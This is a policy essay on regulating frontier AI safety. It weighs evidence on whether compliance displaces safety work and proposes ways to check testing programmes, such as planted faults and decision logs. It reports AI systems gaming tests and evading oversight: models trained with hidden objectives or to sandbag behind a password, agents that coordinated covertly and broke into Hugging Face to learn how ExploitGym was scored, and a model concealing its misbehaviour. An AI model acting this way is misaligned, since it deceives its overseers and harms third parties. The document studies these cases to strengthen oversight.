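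Commercial pressure also displaces safety work. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, reported workers' concerns more than a year before the EU's duties for developers applied, so compliance with those duties can't have caused the concerns. A study that attributed every safety project abandoned after a law took effect to that law would therefore overstate how much safety work compliance displaced.

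### Karnofsky's account of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a developer is about a voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of "responsible scaling policies" in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and led the work on the version of its policy that the company adopted in February 2026. Earlier versions tied levels of dangerous ability to sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't implement the required safeguards.

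Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized filters that block such requests largely because the policy required them. The filters also needed cooperation from many departments. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep their running costs low, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who could have exemptions, and made sure partner companies ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, only some teams would have made this a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

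Anthropic (2026) agrees that the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards. But Karnofsky is unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved all the effort it got, and concedes that the researchers might have done something better with their time. The policy moved people from one kind of safety work to another, but nobody knows which kind would have reduced risk more.

In a reply to Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the work had achieved much. He thought people could jailbreak practically any model with about ten hours of effort, which he considered a minor inconvenience for anyone serious about building a weapon. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject.

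The policy's effect on security was mixed. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to protect its model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which slow the theft of something as large as a model. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others had a much easier goal in mind.

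The next safety level would have required protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well become capable enough to trigger this requirement within two years, but Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. Staff could only try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon, so the earlier urgency disappeared. This was also when Karnofsky felt the pressure to find that models were below the thresholds.

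Anthropic had behaved differently when it could manage the consequences. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The contrast supports Karnofsky's view that a target works best if it is ambitious but achievable, although both examples come from one company.

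### How much weight the account deserves

Karnofsky has reasons to stress the old policy's faults. He had been pushing for its replacement since February 2025, and he is married to Anthropic's president. His account includes no figures for staff or spending. But he also admits that the company may have neglected ordinary security and that its risk assessments were under pressure, which doesn't make Anthropic look good.

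Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Habryka recalls more than a dozen times when employees called the policy binding. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that the policy allowed weaker safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, find some truth in both positions. The old commitments were conditional, but Anthropic gave the impression that they were binding and didn't correct it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that admitting the limits was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

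They also describe how Anthropic removed a threshold. The old policy had two thresholds for automated AI research, and once a model reached the lower one, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy keeps only a threshold similar to the higher one. This relieves the pressure to deny that a model has crossed the lower threshold, but Anthropic no longer has to make that argument.

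A company can be wrong to abandon a policy even if the policy distorts its judgment. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic's safety staff have done more useful work since the company dropped its commitment to pause in February, so we can't tell whether the commitment was displacing that work. The company's risk assessments have remained open to question. METR's disagreement with it about an early warning threshold concerned July, five months after the change, so the old commitment can't explain it.

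### What carries over to law

Anthropic wrote its policy, interpreted it and could replace it. The state laws leave developers much of that freedom, and none of them requires a pause when a model reaches a certain ability. A developer under state law therefore faces the pressure Karnofsky describes only if its own framework ties a burdensome safeguard to a threshold, as OpenAI's did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The developer can avoid that pressure by promising less, but this would make the framework less useful.

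The EU's Code of Practice is closer to Anthropic's old policy because signatories must not release a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. But the AI Office can reject their judgment. This should make a high score harder to explain away, though it may also encourage signatories to spend more time defending their interpretation.

Fines change these incentives only if they are large compared with the cost of delay. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would delay its release and cost the developer $100 million, a $1 million fine would do little to encourage honesty.

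Laws could also skew security work, as Anthropic's policy may have done. California's list of subjects for a framework includes the security of unreleased model weights, but not of the company's other systems. A security team that worked only from that list could easily neglect those other systems, which is the mistake Karnofsky fears Anthropic made.

### Research on audits and safety paperwork

*The Audit Society*, by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, is the best-known account of empty checking. Power describes how audits spread beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment from the early 1980s. He argues that auditors often check an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself, which can become a comforting ritual. An organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, making the audit a formality,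 or the audit may change what people do all day, which can displace more useful work.

Power reached these conclusions by interpreting developments in many fields, not by comparing audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. His book therefore provides good hypotheses but doesn't estimate how often audits fail. Maltby disputes the thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society* but acknowledges its extraordinary success.

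The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied symbolic compliance, in which an organisation shows visible signs of obeying a law without necessarily serving its purpose. In a 1992 study of 346 American organisations, she traced how they responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by setting up special offices and written rules. In 2011, she and her colleagues reported on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. AI regulators could make the same mistake if they accept a safety committee or a long framework as evidence that a model is safe.

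But some of these structures work. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared employment records from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 and found that making particular people responsible for diversity increased the share of women and Black people in management more than diversity training did. Anthropic's jailbreak work had a similar advantage, because one officer was responsible for the policy and met regularly with the departments involved.

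Researchers on workplace safety have come closest to studying displacement. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities meant to manage safety from actually preventing injuries. Because it is hard to show that a workplace is safe, organisations offer evidence of their activities instead. Rae and Provan add that this work may be necessary even if it prevents no injuries, because a company may be unable to operate if it can't convince others that it is doing enough. An AI developer's customers and investors might also demand safety documents without a legal requirement, so repealing a law might not free all the time that staff now spend on them.

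Rae and Provan present a model of how organisations behave, not a measurement. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) describes safety professionals at work, who concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and dealing with colleagues, and found it difficult to work on physical hazards. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, which is a warning sign that the task is a formality. But the study can't show that regulation was the cause, or that the professionals would otherwise have removed hazards.

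The podcast episode *Do audits improve the safety of work* discusses Ben Hutchinson's study of 327 corrective actions that followed safety audits, and argues that audits often deal with documents instead of actual safety. Such a study can show what auditors ask companies to fix, but showing that the audits displaced something better would also require evidence of what the companies would have fixed without them.

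Paperwork can also conceal a danger that a serious assessment would have found. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire danger and prevented the loss.

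Haddon-Cave had access to the documents and the people involved, so this is strong evidence about one safety case. It isn't evidence that the safety case took resources from better work, because he also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation for distracting people from safety. He wanted to keep the assessments but make them shorter and more practical.

### Evidence that rules improve safety

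Other research shows that compulsory checks can prevent harm. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Random selection makes it much easier to attribute the improvement to the inspections, so this study is stronger evidence than any of the research on paperwork.

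Plants in Gujarat also cut their emissions once a trial led pollution auditors to report more honestly. In both cases, someone visited the site and examined the hazard. An auditor who checks only whether an AI developer held the meetings its framework promises may not have the same effect.

*Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in England's health service, makes the broader claim that aviation, nuclear power and rail achieved "transformative reductions in harm" after formal safety management became a legal requirement. This is weaker evidence, because equipment and training also improved then. Still, their record makes it hard to argue that compulsory safety systems must become empty rituals.

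For frontier AI, Karnofsky's story about jailbreaks is the best evidence that a written commitment can produce protections a company would otherwise lack. Writing about the protections also helped, so a developer would be wrong to count all of it as displaced safety work. When Anthropic had to explain in May 2025 why its new safeguards met its standard, staff gathered information from across the company and understood the weaknesses better. Later, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

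Legal duties may also have led developers to cover more risks. The Code's requirements probably explain why Anthropic and OpenAI address harmful manipulation in their legal frameworks but not in their main voluntary policies. But OpenAI's framework sets no tiers for that risk, so the law may have changed the document more than the testing.

Many other legal requirements copy what developers already did. Anthropic adopted its policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, before any of these laws required a framework. Karnofsky thinks regulators find it much easier to require existing practices than new ones. A law that only requires existing practices displaces little work, but its main benefit is to make it harder for developers to abandon them. CSET argues that the safety chapter of the EU's Code goes "far beyond current industry practices" and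 could meaningfully improve safety if enough developers adopt it. If the chapter does go that far, it also creates more new work, and is more likely to displace other work if companies don't hire extra people.

### How strong each claim is

| Claim | Evidence from frontier AI | Evidence from other fields | Features of a rule that make it likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance displaces safety work** | Unproven: one insider's account of a voluntary policy, and cost estimates that assume away the problem | Weak: studies describe what safety staff do, but not what they would have done otherwise | Only specialists can do the paperwork; several filings repeat it; deadlines fall just before releases; the rule favours one narrow measure |
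| **Rules distort results** | Moderate for pressure on developers, weak for results that it actually changed | Strong: repeat measurements in Gujarat exposed false reports | Crossing one line is very expensive; the test is ambiguous; the developer or an auditor it pays judges the result |
| **Companies comply only symbolically** | Moderate: developers interpret vague promises in their own favour | Strong for discrimination law, weaker for safety audits | The duty is vague; officials check documents instead of models; no result counts as a failure |
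| **Rules improve safety** | Moderate for jailbreaks at Anthropic, weak for the laws themselves | Strong for random inspections and independent audits | The target is ambitious but achievable; a named person is responsible; outsiders check the hazard itself |

A regulator can reduce symbolic compliance by replacing a vague duty with a precise one, such as a requirement to protect model weights in a particular way. But if that method turns out to be a poor choice, the rule will keep people working on it. It is usually better to specify the result, for example by requiring developers to stop outside testers from stealing a dummy file the size of the model. Security staff can then choose the method and change it when attackers change tactics.

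Regulators can reduce the pressure to distort results by spreading the consequences over several thresholds. Suppose a single threshold triggers safeguards that cost $500 million. A developer whose model scores just above it could save all of that by finding a reason to lower the score. If five thresholds each added $100 million in safeguards, getting the score below one of them would save only $100 million. The developer would have more thresholds to dispute, so regulators should still have outsiders repeat tests whose results fall close to a threshold.

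## Check that the testing programme can still find a problem

Repeating a test can show whether its score was right, but a testing programme can get every score right and still miss a danger. The filings won't show this, because a report that finds no problems looks the same whether the model is safe or the tests are weak. Developers and regulators therefore need ways to test the programme itself.

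### Keep a log of decisions

The easiest check is a decision log that lists every test result from the past year and the release, safeguard or plan it changed. If a result changed nothing, the team writes down which result would have. If no result would have changed anything, the team redesigns or drops the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains enough detail for an outsider to fill in a few lines for Sol, the strongest model in that family, and its two smaller versions:

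| Test | Result | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking puzzles, with a threshold for "High" ability** | All three models exceeded the threshold | Little for Sol, because OpenAI already treated the previous model as High; low scores could have kept the smaller models out of that class |
| **Search for unknown flaws in well-defended software, with a threshold for "Critical" ability** | Sol produced no complete attack | A complete attack would have been strong evidence for putting Sol in the highest risk class |
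| **ExploitGym and two other hacking tests** | Sol did best of the three models on ExploitGym | Nothing that OpenAI specified, since it calls these tests "informational" and sets no threshold |

ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI says such tests help it design safeguards, so they may well have affected its plans. Anyone logging that effect would have to name the safeguard involved.

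A low count of changed decisions is hard to interpret. Suppose 15 tests in a year could each have changed a decision, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that none did is 0.95^15, or 46%, so one year without a change proves little. The chance of three such years in a row is 10%, and by then the team should suspect that its thresholds are out of reach.

At 15 minutes an entry, a developer with 200 results a year would spend 50 hours on the log. If engineers know that a jailbreak test is coming, they may fix the model beforehand. The official run then leads to no changes, and the log can miss the test's effect unless the team also records those earlier fixes, which it should. The log also can't show risks that nobody tested for.

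### Plant faults and count what the testers find

A developer can also give its testers models with known hidden flaws and count how many they find. In its October review, METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and this exercise would provide some evidence either way.

Suppose the testers find a flaw in 6 of 10 models that have it. Their sensitivity, the share of flawed models they catch, is 60%, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 88%. Suppose also that they raise a false alarm on 5% of sound models, and that 10% of new models have the flaw. Out of 1,000 new models, 100 would have the flaw, and the testers would miss 40 of those and clear 855 of the 900 sound ones. A model they clear would therefore have a 40 in 895 chance of being flawed, or about 4.5%.

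A clean result would therefore reduce the risk by a little more than half. The remaining risk is 8% if the true sensitivity is at the bottom of the interval and 1.4% if it is at the top. Alarms are uncertain too, because the testers would flag 45 sound models along with 60 flawed ones.

In 2025, Anthropic ran blind audits of a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how training rewards a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Because all four teams examined the same model, the result suggests that most teams could find that fault, but it doesn't indicate how many other faults a team would find.

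People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool.

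The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a real flaw, so a developer should plant faults in several ways and report each result separately.

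These figures also overstate the agent's ability, because it got ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI exercise that included sound models. One team prepared five models. Two hid some of their ability unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the two that hid their ability and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than tossing a coin would get right on average.

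Training a model on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes also improved models with no hidden ability, so it works better for removing the problem than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that their ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The testers' 240 hours amount to about six weeks of work for one person, and somebody also has to build the models. The main weakness of planting faults is that they may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by accident. Anthropic has tested whether its pre-release audits would expose a model that was trying to sabotage the company. The audits can catch an overt saboteur, but that is little evidence of whether they would catch a model that hides its intentions well.

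OpenAI uses invented cases to test the monitor that checks for misbehaviour by its models when staff use them. Only those cases have triggered the monitor's highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor can therefore detect the cases OpenAI's staff imagined, but it may still have missed real ones.

### Compare past tests with real events

A real incident can test the programme without anyone planting a fault. A reviewer can list what made the incident possible and then check whether an earlier test covered each item.

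In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on Sol and a research model it didn't plan to release. It intended each AI agent to work alone in an isolated environment, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on Sol.

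Earlier tests had only partly covered hacking ability. In the system card, dated two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI reported that Sol couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. AISI had judged Sol capable of attacking at least small company networks with weak defences. OpenAI later concluded that the agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". OpenAI's earlier finding about Sol may still have been correct, because the research model did most of the work and hundreds of agents shared their discoveries. But tests of Sol couldn't show what a different model would do, or what so many agents could do together.

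On 26 June, METR (2026) had also reported detecting more cheating by Sol than by any other public model in the same test set-up. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model concealed its misbehaviour. METR called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had caught and disclosed this, because it suggested that the company would also detect worse behaviour. The break-in weakens that argument, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. METR had also warned that testing before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

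Nobody had tested whether the models would attack real infrastructure to cheat on ExploitGym until OpenAI built a test for this after the incident. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products, which the agents in July were running without, can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

The company hadn't tested its response either. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents running ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this period. The agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise how significant the agents' communication was. An unannounced drill with a similar alert could have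 exposed this problem by showing whether anyone would stop the run.

Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Hindsight also helps explain OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying the incident, so the incident can't test it independently, and newly planted faults would be more informative.

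The comparison should lead to changes in the tests or a recorded reason for keeping them as they are. OpenAI plans to run alignment tests on models that it uses only internally, and to search for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests don't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the August models kept the same hacking classification and safeguards as the July versions. That may have been reasonable, since the agents had been running without the product's safeguards, but a decision log should show who considered a change and why they decided against it.

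A thorough comparison can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They had so much material that they relied on Sol to analyse most of it. Some of the attacking agents had also run on Sol, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Even a perfect review would cover only incidents that somebody had noticed.

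### Retire tests that no longer separate models

Most of OpenAI's old hacking puzzles were saturated, so it assembled 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. Sol scored 96.7% on the new set in the first system card to use it. Puzzles chosen because one model fails them may stay useful for only a release or two, so a team should start building the next set before it needs one.

METR's software tasks have a similar limit. METR estimates the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If a model solved three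 of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be from 15% to 95%.

Tasks that every model fails may be very hard or impossible. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its version of ExploitGym have never been solved by any model. If those 198 are impossible, no model can score above 78% without cheating, and a threshold of 80% would never trigger action. Wijk and colleagues cite a higher estimate, that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless models solved some of the other tasks in an unintended way.

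Impossible tasks also made the July break-in more likely, because agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Before using a task, a team should have an expert solve it or at least confirm that a solution exists. This can take days for a difficult task, but it also prevents the team from mistaking a broken test for a safe model.

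When a developer retires a test of a dangerous ability because every model passes, it must keep assuming that its models have that ability. It should also run the old test and its replacement on the same model at least once, which requires one extra run, so that readers can compare the scores.

### Reserve time for questions no law asks

Before July, a developer could probably have met every legal requirement without asking what a thousand agents would do if they found a way to communicate. The EU's Code requires some open-ended testing, but release deadlines can easily reduce it to a few days. A developer can protect this work by reserving a fixed share of its testers' time for it. For a team of 20, 10% is equivalent to two full-time testers. Nobody knows the right share, so the team could start at 10% and adjust it according to how often the work leads to a new test or safeguard.

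Anthropic has published an example of this kind of search. Its researchers looked for striking failures and tailored many of the scenarios to the models they were studying. They therefore warn against comparing failure rates between models, since one model may do worse only because a scenario suits its weaknesses. After each discovery, they ask whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. If the answer to both is yes, the team should write new scenarios and turn the discovery into a regular test. A score from that test would be suitable for a filing, unlike the failure rate from the original search.

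Many searches will find nothing, and testers tend to look for problems they already know about. Inviting a security engineer or a fraud investigator to propose questions would help testers look beyond those known problems.

### When the checks become formalities

A developer can carry out all of these checks without learning anything. Regulators can make that harder by asking for evidence that is difficult to produce afterwards:

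| Check | How it becomes a formality | What a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision log** | The team credits tests with decisions that managers had already made, or counts trivial changes | The release plan from before the tests, and interviews about a few randomly chosen entries |
| **Planted faults** | The team plants obvious faults, or ones the testers have seen before | Faults planted by an outsider, an undisclosed number of sound models, and a report of every miss and false alarm |
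| **Comparison with events** | The developer chooses minor incidents or leaves out its own decisions | Incidents chosen by the regulator, including some at other companies, and an account of how staff handled early warnings |
| **Retirement of tests** | The developer drops a test when the results become inconvenient | The last results, the assumption that remains in force, and the replacement test |
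| **Reserved time** | Staff relabel required work as open-ended research | The questions studied, the hours spent, and the searches that found nothing |

The terms of Wijk and colleagues' investigation show how a developer could narrow a review. OpenAI set the dates it covered, could redact non-public information, and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the scope. The investigators disclosed these limits, and their review still had value because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. But a developer with something to hide could offer the same initial terms and give no further access. A regulator could instead set the scope itself and choose incidents from the reports that developers must file or from public collections such as the AI Incident Database.

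If a regulator fines a developer for reporting that its testers missed four of ten planted faults, the developer has a reason to plant easier faults next year. It would be better to require the developer to improve its testing methods and repeat the exercise with new faults, and to reserve fines for developers that conceal the results.
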